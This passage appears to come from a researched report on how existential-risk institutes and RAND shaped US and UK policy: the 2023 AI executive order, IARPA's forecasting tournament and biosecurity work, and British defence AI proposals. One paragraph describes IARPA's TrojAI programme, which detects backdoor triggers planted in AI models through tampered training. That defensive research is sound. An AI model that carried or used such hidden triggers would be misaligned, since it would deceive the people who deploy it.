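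In September 2023, Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, made six recommendations in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Cruz found all six in the order that Biden signed about six weeks later. Together with RAND's admission that it had helped, this is good evidence that RAND's advice influenced the order's text.

It is harder to say whether the order would have been different without RAND. Officials might have chosen the main provisions themselves and asked RAND for workable wording, or they might have adopted ideas that were new to them. Earlier White House drafts could show whether the provisions predated RAND's advice. Officials also didn't need to believe that AI might cause human extinction to support the provisions, since one worried about computer hacking or biological weapons would also want to see companies' safety tests.

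The order is even weaker evidence of FHI's influence. Matheny's affiliation there had ended 13 years earlier, and according to RAND he did not work on the order. The episode does show that a large defence research organisation, with a president who cared about existential risk and a small share of its money from Open Philanthropy, could get its text to the White House.

Some critics went further than the evidence allowed. The Daily Beast had to correct its article on whether RAND drafted the order, and the amended version says that RAND "heavily shaped" it. The article also linked a separate State Department-funded report on AI to effective altruism, although the report's co-author Edouard Harris had said he was not part of the movement. The Daily Beast relied on his years of posting on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people worried about AI, and on his past collaboration with a research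 institute that shares those worries, though it admitted that the nature of that work was unclear. By this reasoning, almost any AI safety researcher could count as part of the network, because most of them have read the same websites and met the same people.

### Questions from Congress

The first questions came in December 2023, when members of the House of Representatives wrote to NIST about how it planned to carry out its new AI safety work. They pointed to "significant disagreement" among experts over how to measure or even define AI safety, according to a Wired report that AIPressRoom reproduced. The Daily Beast reported that Democrats and Republicans had asked for more transparency about the links between RAND, effective altruism and NIST's new AI Safety Institute. A NIST spokesperson, Jennifer Huergo, confirmed that the agency had the letter and said it would "respond through the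 appropriate channels". On 19 December, NIST asked outside experts and companies for their views on standards for testing AI, although it is unclear whether the letter prompted this.

The Daily Beast relayed a report by VentureBeat, a technology news site, that NIST staff were in revolt over plans to bring Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, into the AI Safety Institute. They worried about his views and his ties to effective altruism. Christiano had put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% once AI systems reach human-level intelligence. But he had also helped invent a standard method of training language models, a technical qualification for the job that was unrelated to effective altruism.

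In mid-2024 Cruz wrote to four federal bodies, including the Department of Commerce, about staff on loan from outside organisations. Biden's order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and the White House announced in April 2024 that they had finished all those due by then. The administration had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that agencies had used borrowed staff to help complete the tasks, and he asked for details by 15 July.

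His best point was that agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office, so Congress could not easily find out how many there were or who was paying. His claim that "large AI technology companies" were steering policy from the inside was weaker, because the payments he cited came from two individuals with technology fortunes, Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and not from the companies.

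Cruz then wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He asked RAND to explain its role in the order in detail, name everyone who had worked on it or advised the government about it, and identify staff who had received pay from another organisation since January 2021. He also asked for a list of federal grants and contracts on AI or misinformation and, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), a list of meetings. The questions about drafting and pay were reasonable for a legislator to ask, but the rest of the letter tied them to an accusation that the order was part of a campaign to censor Americans online. RAND's advice on testing AI models does little to support that accusation.

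In the letter, Cruz also described Matheny as one of five members of the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. Matheny had been one of the first trustees but had stepped down in December 2023. RAND's statement that he had no role in crafting the order matters because his membership was a potential conflict of interest for the two months around it.

In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the Department of Justice whether GovAI had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people to disclose political work they do in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal. FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* reports that he pointed to a San Francisco conference that GovAI was planning with the British government's AI institute. He also cited GovAI's comments on American AI policy and its evidence to a Senate forum.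 In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he discussed these activities alongside the Biden administration's cooperation with Britain and the European Union, which he said Congress had never ordered.

GovAI told FedScoop that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required. Running a conference with a government body is evidence of a working relationship. However, the law applies only if GovAI was acting for the British government, and the conference alone does not establish that.

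### The order's repeal and the attacks of 2026

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. RAND's access to the White House had helped it get provisions into the order, but RAND could not protect them from a new president. In an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quoted in his letter, RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider more permanent legislation.

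The argument about the network continued without the order. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of using "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Fortune (2025) also quoted a defence of the funding as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits. The poll is poor evidence for Sacks's charge, because differences between the two countries' media, politics and job markets could also explain the gap.

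In March 2026 Sacks complained that Biden's AI staff had gone straight to Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site. The company did hire Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had both worked on AI in the administration, as well as Buchanan.

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks moves between government and business, also objected to AI companies hiring former Biden officials. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argued that the industry uses such hires to obtain lax regulation and lucrative contracts, whereas Sacks feared that the same sort of people would bring too much regulation. A list of career moves cannot settle which of them is right, because it does not show what the people did in each job.

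In September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development and Trump had dismissed the danger as a hoax, the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" online. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes the Pentagon's posts as part of a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

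Forlini argues that the administration attacked an unfamiliar movement to discredit wider public concern about AI, because it did not want regulation to slow American companies in their race with China or to hurt a stock market that AI shares had lifted. The officials' statements were about the movement's ideas and motives, and added no evidence that Open Philanthropy had controlled anyone's research.

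Researchers with ties to the movement could still lose opportunities because of the hostility. An official who wants their advice now has to consider how her superiors would see it. RAND may be less exposed because so much of its work has nothing to do with effective altruism. In July 2026, two months before its posts, the Pentagon was prepared to pay RAND's defence research institute almost $1 billion for war-game modelling, according to *Пентагон готов заплатить RAND за моделирование военных игр* (2026), a report by Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti.

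## Research commissioned by the US intelligence community

IARPA pays universities and companies to work on problems that American intelligence agencies have not solved. Much of this research is public, so it is clearer evidence of what the agencies wanted than a private consultation is. IARPA's best-known programme, a forecasting tournament, made forecasts of world events far more accurate, but analysts rarely cited such forecasts in their reports. Jason Matheny, director from 2015, expanded IARPA's biosecurity work and had his staff consider how an adversary might misuse the research they funded. Ordinary security concerns can explain most of these choices.

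### From an intelligence need to a competition

Intelligence agencies list gaps in their abilities in documents such as the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. An IARPA programme manager then writes a call for research proposals to address one of these gaps. Matheny told Eaves (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that managers leave the inventing to outsiders and look for ways to measure what works. Managers stay for five years at most. IARPA has no laboratory, and by late 2016 it had worked with about 500 organisations, roughly half of them colleges and universities.

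A manager must first get the programme approved by answering a standard set of questions named after George Heilmeier, a former head of the military research agency DARPA. They cover the programme's purpose, how people do the job now, what is new about the approach, who would benefit, and the risks, cost and timetable. The manager must also say how IARPA will know whether the research has succeeded. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), Matheny said that suitable projects probably had a 5% to 50% chance of working. IARPA would turn down a proposal for a better phone camera, because companies would soon build one anyway.

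IARPA then pays several teams to work on the same problem at once, so it does not have to guess in advance which method will work best. It scores them all on the same measure and stops funding those that fall behind. Outside bodies such as RAND often do the testing.

Before each programme starts, officials also weigh the advantages and disadvantages of keeping it secret. Forecasting research needed academics, most of whom have no security clearance, and members of the public, whom a secret programme cannot recruit.

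### The forecasting tournament

Matheny became interested in forecasting through *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and many were little better than chance. IARPA launched the Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE) in 2010 to find out whether anyone could do better, and ran it as a tournament from 2011 to 2015.

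Five teams competed. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists their lead contractors as Applied Research Associates, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, George Mason University, Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group and the University of California, Berkeley. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, both at the University of Pennsylvania, led the Good Judgment Project, which shared its contract with the University of California. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* describes how University of Melbourne researchers on one of the teams had small groups of forecasters exchange evidence and rate one another's contributions.

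Each year the teams answered about 100 questions on politics, economics and conflict. Every question needed a deadline and an answer that nobody could dispute. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Others concerned the price of oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and the release of a Kurdish leader from a Turkish prison. In the first two years the questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so the tournament tested foresight over months rather than decades.

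The Good Judgment Project started its first year with 2,246 participants and its second with 1,648 (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and the average age was 36. They earned $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. Over four years the project collected more than a million forecasts on over 500 events (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). Matheny said the whole tournament involved tens of thousands of people and millions of judgements.

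### The Brier score

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. For a set of N forecasts of yes-or-no events, it is the mean of the squared errors:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

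Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and it happens. Their scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.087. The mean of their forecasts, 0.733, scores better, at (0.733 − 1)², or 0.071. The score of the mean forecast always equals the average individual score minus the variance of the forecasts, here 0.016, so averaging helps most when people disagree.

The third person did better than the group, but nobody could have known beforehand that she would. Matheny told Statecraft that relying on one star forecaster worked poorly, even when IARPA looked for the best person in a particular field.

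The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%. Squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a forecast of 90% for something that never happens scores 0.81.

### Training, teams and weighting

The Good Judgment Project assigned volunteers at random to different working conditions to test what made them more accurate. Some took a training module of about 45 minutes that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others joined teams of up to 25 people in the first year and 15 in the second, where they shared news and criticised one another's reasoning.

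At the end of the first year, the project put its best 60 forecasters, the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. The table gives average scores from the second year. Mellers and colleagues added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those from the formula above.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
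|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

For people who worked alone, training helped throughout the life of a question. In teams it helped less consistently, perhaps because untrained members learned good habits from their teammates. The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained volunteers working alone were in the last week.

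The top forecasters' lead also shows that their first-year results were not just luck, since lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average. But the project had chosen them for their ability, so the comparison cannot separate their talent from the benefit of working together. Being told they were exceptional may also have encouraged them to try harder, a possibility that Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues wanted to test (*Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014).

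The largest gain came from the way the project combined forecasts. Its algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with a good record, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. It made this adjustment because each person usually has only part of the group's information. If several people independently think an event is likely, together they have grounds for more confidence than any of them has alone.

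The algorithm converts each probability into odds, p/(1 − p), takes their geometric mean and raises it to a power estimated from earlier results. With equal weights, forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 give mean odds of about 3.16, or a probability of 76%. An illustrative power of 2 raises that to 91%. If the event happens, the score is 0.008, compared with 0.071 for the simple mean, and lower scores are better. If it does not happen, the score is 0.83 rather than 0.54, so too high a power can make the forecast score much worse.

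Tetlock and colleagues estimated that the algorithm improved accuracy by 35% over unweighted averaging. Training and collaboration each added about 10%, and finding and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly another 10% of the lead over rival teams. These percentages have different baselines, so they cannot be added together.

The project's best methods beat the simple average of its control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. A 60% improvement would turn a score of 0.20 into 0.08. IARPA had aimed for more than 50%. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, puts the margin over the benchmark higher, at about 70%. It also reports that the other four teams struggled to recruit and keep enough people, which probably explains some of the project's lead over them.

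The volunteers in the control group were untrained and worked alone. Beating their average by 60% was an achievement, but it does not show how the winners would have done against professional intelligence analysts.

### The disputed comparison with analysts

In November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's best forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret material. People often cited the claim as proof that superforecasters outperform intelligence analysts.

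The published evidence comes from a later study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a classified website where analysts traded points on future events. If a contract that pays one point when an event happens trades at 0.60, that implies a chance of roughly 60%. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

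That method combined the forecasts of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. In *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* (Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler), two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, accepted that no data directly compared superforecasters with analysts. They also admitted that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. The company sells forecasts, so these admissions went against its own interest.

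The comparison also mixed differences in who was forecasting with differences in how the organisers combined the forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research, found that volunteers trading in their own market did about as well as the analysts. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several other methods came within 2% of it.

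This suggests that much of the 34.7% came from better arithmetic, which the agencies could have applied to their own analysts' answers. A reply to the review added that analysts specialise, and that nobody outside the agencies knows whether they were answering questions in their own fields. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been asked about the price of the rouble.

In a separate study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner compared the accuracy of the analysts' market with that of the reports analysts normally write. They had readers turn the wording of 41 reports on more than 30 regions into probabilities. The market was more accurate. But the readers' own forecasts were closely related to the probabilities they inferred from the reports, so the study may partly have measured how well the readers could forecast.

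### What the agencies did with the method

The analysts' market attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people between 2010 and 2020, then lost its funding. The National Intelligence Council had agreed to run it but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their research role.

For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals about what had gone wrong. One estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market only 10 to 20 times during its existence. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts like the Good Judgment Project's in a report, though the agencies did circulate the project's training material.

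Of those interviewed, 60% mentioned bureaucratic politics, 56% a lack of interest in numerical probabilities and 48% ignorance of the method's accuracy. Only 8% blamed difficult software or opaque calculations. The sample was small, and the interviewers found many people through earlier forecasting projects. But people who liked the method had little reason to exaggerate how much the agencies had ignored it.

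Analysts usually express uncertainty in words, which readers can misunderstand. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly thought this meant the odds were better than that. The National Intelligence Council now ties such phrases to ranges of probability on a seven-point scale, but the scale still loses information. When Mellers and colleagues rounded the superforecasters' numbers to coarser scales, the forecasts became less accurate.

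Numbers also let a manager see who was wrong. Matheny told Statecraft that having your homework graded is uncomfortable, and he repeated the economist Robin Hanson's suspicion that leaders care more about their status than about accuracy. The agencies had no systematic record of their own accuracy to compare with the market's, which Friedman and Zeckhauser complained about in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

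Matheny had been more positive while he was still director, telling The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the work had doubled the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts and had spread throughout the intelligence agencies. He could not give an unclassified example. Thousands of analysts used the market, and some may have learned from it without citing it, so his account is compatible with the interviews if "spread" means that people tried the tools. His account does not show that the forecasts changed what presidents and ministers read.

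American officials have repeatedly returned to crowd forecasting. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that the National Intelligence Council would try it again. INFER, a public platform that provided forecasts to the US government, later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Forecasting had still not become routine by May 2026, sixteen years after IARPA began the research. That month RAND published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026), an attempt to fit forecasting to the techniques that analysts already use.

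Britain went further for a while. In April 2020 the government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a website where officials forecast events for the intelligence agencies. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to estimate how likely China was to invade Taiwan by a given date, or how far Covid rates would fall. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who oversees analytical standards across the British agencies, ran the site. Matheny said IARPA's work had prompted the British project.

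By February 2023 Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters, and INFER (2023) announced that the two platforms would run the same questions about science and technology and compare the results. Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that Cosmic Bazaar has since closed, though its work may resume. In both countries the forecasting method lasted as long as someone senior protected its budget.

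### Biosecurity, AI security and laboratory accidents

The tournament's questions had little to do with human extinction. Some of IARPA's other programmes were much closer to what the existential-risk institutes study.

In December 2016 Matheny told Eaves that biosecurity had received IARPA's largest increase in investment over the previous year. He gave three reasons why biology was hard for intelligence agencies. First, a pathogen copies itself, so a small stock can become a large arsenal. Second, the skills and equipment were spreading, and techniques that once required graduate students had reached high schools. Third, a laboratory making a weapon can look much like one making a vaccine, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials that are harder to hide.

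Two programmes from this period addressed the last of these problems. Researchers in Fun GCAT looked for better ways to recognise dangerous DNA sequences, including in orders placed with DNA manufacturers. Those in FELIX developed methods for telling whether someone had genetically engineered an organism. Both programmes could help against a pandemic that threatened civilisation, and would also help an agency investigate a much smaller attack.

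Matheny worried more about accidents than about terrorism or war, because far more people work with dangerous organisms innocently than maliciously. IARPA therefore funded a study called Bystander Research in Technical Environments (BRITE), on how to get laboratory staff to report colleagues who break safety rules. People dislike informing on colleagues, so researchers ran experiments in working laboratories to learn what would make reporting more acceptable, with foreign scientists particularly in mind. Matheny gave no results from the study. He admitted that it did not sound like intelligence work, but argued that it had become relevant because one person's mistake could now cause a catastrophe.

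IARPA's AI safety work has mostly concerned sabotage. In 2019, after Matheny had left, it started TrojAI, a programme to detect hidden triggers in AI models. Someone who tampers with a model's training can make it behave normally until a particular signal appears in its input, such as a sticker on a road sign, and then give the wrong answer. IARPA had teams examine collections of models and identify those with such a trigger. Another programme, SAILS, aimed to stop attackers from extracting private training data from a model.

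An agency that buys AI from outside suppliers obviously needs both. Neither directly addressed the problem Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*, that a very capable machine might pursue aims its makers never intended. Matheny took that problem seriously but did not think the danger was immediate. He told Eaves that a badly programmed system might do exactly what people had told it to do rather than what they meant, and he favoured research on keeping a system's goals close to its designers' intentions.

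### Questions about misuse

The Heilmeier questions ask whether a technology will work, but not what happens if someone steals it. Matheny thought that people in secure buildings overestimated their ability to keep secrets, and that it was prudent to assume at least a 10% chance of theft for a classified technology. As director, he added questions that programme managers had to consider before they began:

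- How long would a rival state need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it, and how long would a well-funded terrorist group need?
- Would the United States regret developing it if someone leaked, stole or copied it, and would any early advantage last?
- How might a foreign intelligence service misinterpret the programme?
- Could defences come before the offensive use, or alongside it?
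- Could the design make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
- Which independent critics should try to defeat it?

The third question concerns the danger, which secrecy can make worse, that a rival may mistake defensive research for a weapons programme and start one of its own. The last question calls for a red team, a group that plays the enemy and looks for weaknesses. Matheny told Statecraft that research agencies rarely use red teams this way, partly because managers dislike seeing their own investments fail.

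He gave DNA synthesisers as an example of nobody asking early enough. Their makers did not build in security from the start, and he said that by 2023 anyone could use commercial machines costing under $100,000 to recreate smallpox or something worse.

The questions changed IARPA's procedure, a more demonstrable effect than most advice on existential risk has had. How often they changed a decision is less clear. Matheny has not publicly identified a programme that IARPA cancelled, redesigned or classified because of the answers, though any good example might be secret.

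### Forecasting human extinction

In 2022 researchers applied the tournament's methods to existential risk, the institutes' central subject. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists a 2022 technical report, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock. Between June and October that year, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which he and Karger helped organise.

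The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, biology, nuclear war or climate. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, and then in mixed teams of experts and superforecasters. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

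The organisers could not calculate Brier scores for forecasts about 2100 for many decades, and they could never reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. They partly got round this by asking participants to guess what others would say and rewarding those who came closest. They also included questions that would have answers within a few years.

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. The groups were furthest apart on AI, where specialists gave a 3% chance of extinction and superforecasters 0.38%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Ord's estimate of one in six is much higher than either group's figure for extinction, but it also includes disasters that humanity survives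 but never recovers from.

Very small probabilities need particular caution because, according to Sandberg, work at FHI showed that the chance of a mistake in the theory or the calculation can be larger than the risk itself. An argument for a figure as low as 0.38% may seem sound and still be wrong.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on short-range questions that had closed. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for AI specialists. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July that year.

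These misses are a reason to doubt the superforecasters' very low estimate for AI, to the extent that it assumed slow progress. They do not show that the experts were right about extinction, because fast progress need not end in disaster. Participants who did well on the short-range questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the others, so short-range accuracy does not help in deciding whose estimates to trust.

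Matheny sees a limit to the method. In *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), he said that researchers disagree too much about when new AI capabilities will arrive, for example, to make precise forecasts. He preferred measures that would help on several timescales, such as safety testing and better laboratory security.

### Existential risk and IARPA's agenda

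FHI said that it advised IARPA on existential risk, and IARPA's director had been an FHI associate. While he was in charge, the agency spent more on engineered pandemics, planned more work on warning of nuclear war and started asking about misuse. These changes may reflect the influence of ideas from Oxford, but the timing alone does not establish that.

Matheny sometimes reasoned as the institutes do. He told The Cipher Brief that only a few kinds of event could derail human progress, and he ranked nuclear war, engineered disease and autonomous systems near the top. The question about building defences first resembles Bostrom's 2002 principle of "differential technological development", which holds that governments should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Matheny used almost the same phrase when he discussed the subject with Statecraft. That is a better sign of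 intellectual influence than a shared interest in pandemics, though by 2023 the phrase had spread well beyond Oxford.

IARPA had sufficient reasons of its own for most of the programmes. Forecasting is a large part of intelligence analysts' work, and Matheny traced his interest in the subject to Tetlock's book. He justified the biosecurity money by the gap between what the agencies could detect and what they needed to. In February 2016 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, had listed genome editing among the threats from weapons of mass destruction in his annual assessment for Congress. Epidemics also weaken governments and economies long before they threaten human survival, as the 1918 influenza did not, though it killed at least 50 million people.

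The misuse questions also have an alternative explanation. Matheny described them to The Cipher Brief as a response to "an era of leaks", and the agency had seen others lose classified tools, so it could have recognised the risk without a philosopher's advice.

A director with no connection to FHI would probably still have funded better forecasts, ways to detect engineered organisms and checks for tampered AI. Such a director might not have introduced BRITE or the misuse questions. Neither was normal practice for an intelligence research agency, and both reflect a concern with accidents and unintended harm that Matheny shared with the institutes. But he had worried about engineered viruses since 2002, before FHI existed. The programme proposals and reviewers' comments from 2015 to 2018 might show whether IARPA's staff drew on FHI's advice or on their director's own fears.

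## British policy documents: which recommendations were taken up

Researchers at FHI and CSER put much of their advice to the British government and Parliament in writing, so outsiders can compare it with what ministers later did. The government adopted few of the proposals in full. It refused to redefine autonomous weapons, and it promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control but did not rule out the use of AI. The institutes' advice is most visible in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), which commits the ministry to considering "extreme and even existential risks" from AI. Institute researchers had commented on drafts of it.

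### The main submissions

FHI researchers wrote a chapter on existential risk for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's 2014 annual report. Most of the detailed proposals came in 2020 and 2021, after Covid-19 had exposed gaps in the government's plans and while it was rewriting several strategies at once.

Toby Ord's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on risk planning, dated 27 January 2021, contained the most specific recommendations. Ord listed the staff of each proposed unit by civil service grade and costed their salaries, pensions and offices. The total was £8.26 million a year, about half for the new units and the rest for their first projects. In CSER's broader evidence to the same inquiry, Avin and colleagues wanted officials to ask which vital system a danger would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why attempts to stop it might fail. They also urged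 Britain to take an early lead on agreements to limit military AI, especially where it affects nuclear forces.

*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) turned many of these ideas into a twelve-month plan, with contributions from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The report says that tens of millions of pounds would buy a great deal of progress. FHI's announcement of the report listed six key recommendations on laboratory research, pandemics, risk management and AI safety funding. None was about defence, although the report contains several defence proposals.

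CSER's reply to the Cabinet Office's consultation on resilience, in September 2021, dealt with a more basic disagreement. The government had suggested that planning for "statistically unlikely" existential risks might not be practicable, and that bodies such as CSER and FHI could watch for changes in their likelihood. Maas and colleagues answered that small yearly risks add up. They cited models that put the chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one nuclear war within n years would be:

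1 − (1 − 0.0117)ⁿ

This comes to 2.3% over two years, 5.7% over five and about 60% over a lifetime of 78 years. A risk that looks minor to an official planning two years ahead can therefore be more likely than not to occur in the lifetime of a child born today. Maas and colleagues also asked what kind of monitoring the government wanted from them, and what it would do if they reported that a risk had suddenly risen.

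In another submission to Parliament, Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton gave evidence on Britain's planned agency for high-risk research, which became the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They wanted it to work on biosecurity, AI and forecasting, and to copy many of the methods of IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, including asking whether one might regret developing a technology. They reported that IARPA expected about half its projects to fail technically, and advised the new agency to accept failures caused by ambition.

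The table shows how the government responded to the main proposals. "Unanswered" means that in its main strategies the government neither took up the proposal nor gave a reason for rejecting it.

| Proposal | Government response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-risk unit in the Ministry of Defence | Existing AI unit kept its policy role | Unanswered |
| New definition of lethal autonomous weapons | Declined to adopt any official definition | Refused |
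| No AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Promised human political control, whatever the use of AI | Partly adopted |
| Regulator for the safety of defence software | Promised new rules on dependable AI | Partly adopted |
| Risk assessment that looks well beyond two years | Five years for some risks | Partly adopted |
| Chief Risk Officer with power over departments | Head of Resilience who sets guidance | Partly adopted |
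| Independent National Extreme Risks Institute | None created | Unanswered |
| National Centre for Biosecurity | Did not accept a parliamentary committee's similar proposal | Refused |
| Biosecurity Leadership Council | Promised in 2023 | Adopted |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | Voluntary guidance | Partly adopted |
| Government capacity to track AI progress | AI Safety Institute | Adopted |

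### A risk unit in the Ministry of Defence

Ord proposed a Defence and Cybersecurity Risk Unit of three civil servants, costing £272,000 a year. One would run it, one would work with a new central Office for Risk Management, and one would work with the rest of the ministry. The unit would try to keep AI out of nuclear command, review the definition of autonomous weapons and run frequent exercises on extreme risks.

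Ord estimated that the wider programme would cost another £1.63 million a year. It included a red team of six experts to rehearse disasters such as a long internet outage, and a new authority to regulate the safety of military software. In January 2021, he estimated that the authority would cost £538,000 a year. By June, *Future Proof* put the figure at £5 million without explaining the increase, so the ministry would have had reason to treat the estimates as rough.

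Under the ministry's 2022 strategy, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets policy and a new Defence AI Centre leads on research and technical questions. The strategy says there is "no single overall owner for AI in Defence", whereas Ord had wanted one senior official to be answerable for how every department handled extreme risks.

The proposed software authority fared slightly better. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) promised a Joint Service Publication on dependable AI that would set out who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. *Future Proof* had asked for a regulation in the form of a Joint Service Publication, but the ministry routinely issues its internal rules in that form, so the match is weak evidence that it was following the institutes' advice.

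### The definition of autonomous weapons

Under the ministry's old definition, an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction", choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, and act to bring about a desired state. Ord and colleagues argued that this required almost human-level intelligence, so no weapon in development would qualify. They wanted a definition closer to those of other governments so that Britain could contribute usefully to arms-control talks. Ord had hoped that the Integrated Review, the government's main statement of foreign and defence policy, would make the change in March 2021, but *Future Proof* still recommended it in June.

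In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons complained that Britain had no operational definition of autonomous weapons, and suggested one. Under this definition, a weapon would be fully autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A fairly simple machine could qualify, because the definition depends on what a weapon can do by itself rather than on how intelligent it is.

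The government refused in February 2024. The Ministry of Defence explained that many people in the debate treat any official definition as the first step towards a treaty banning certain weapons. It feared that a ban could cover systems capable of acting alone even if their controls prevented it, and that hostile states would ignore the ban. Two months later a minister told the Lords that quick agreement on an international instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

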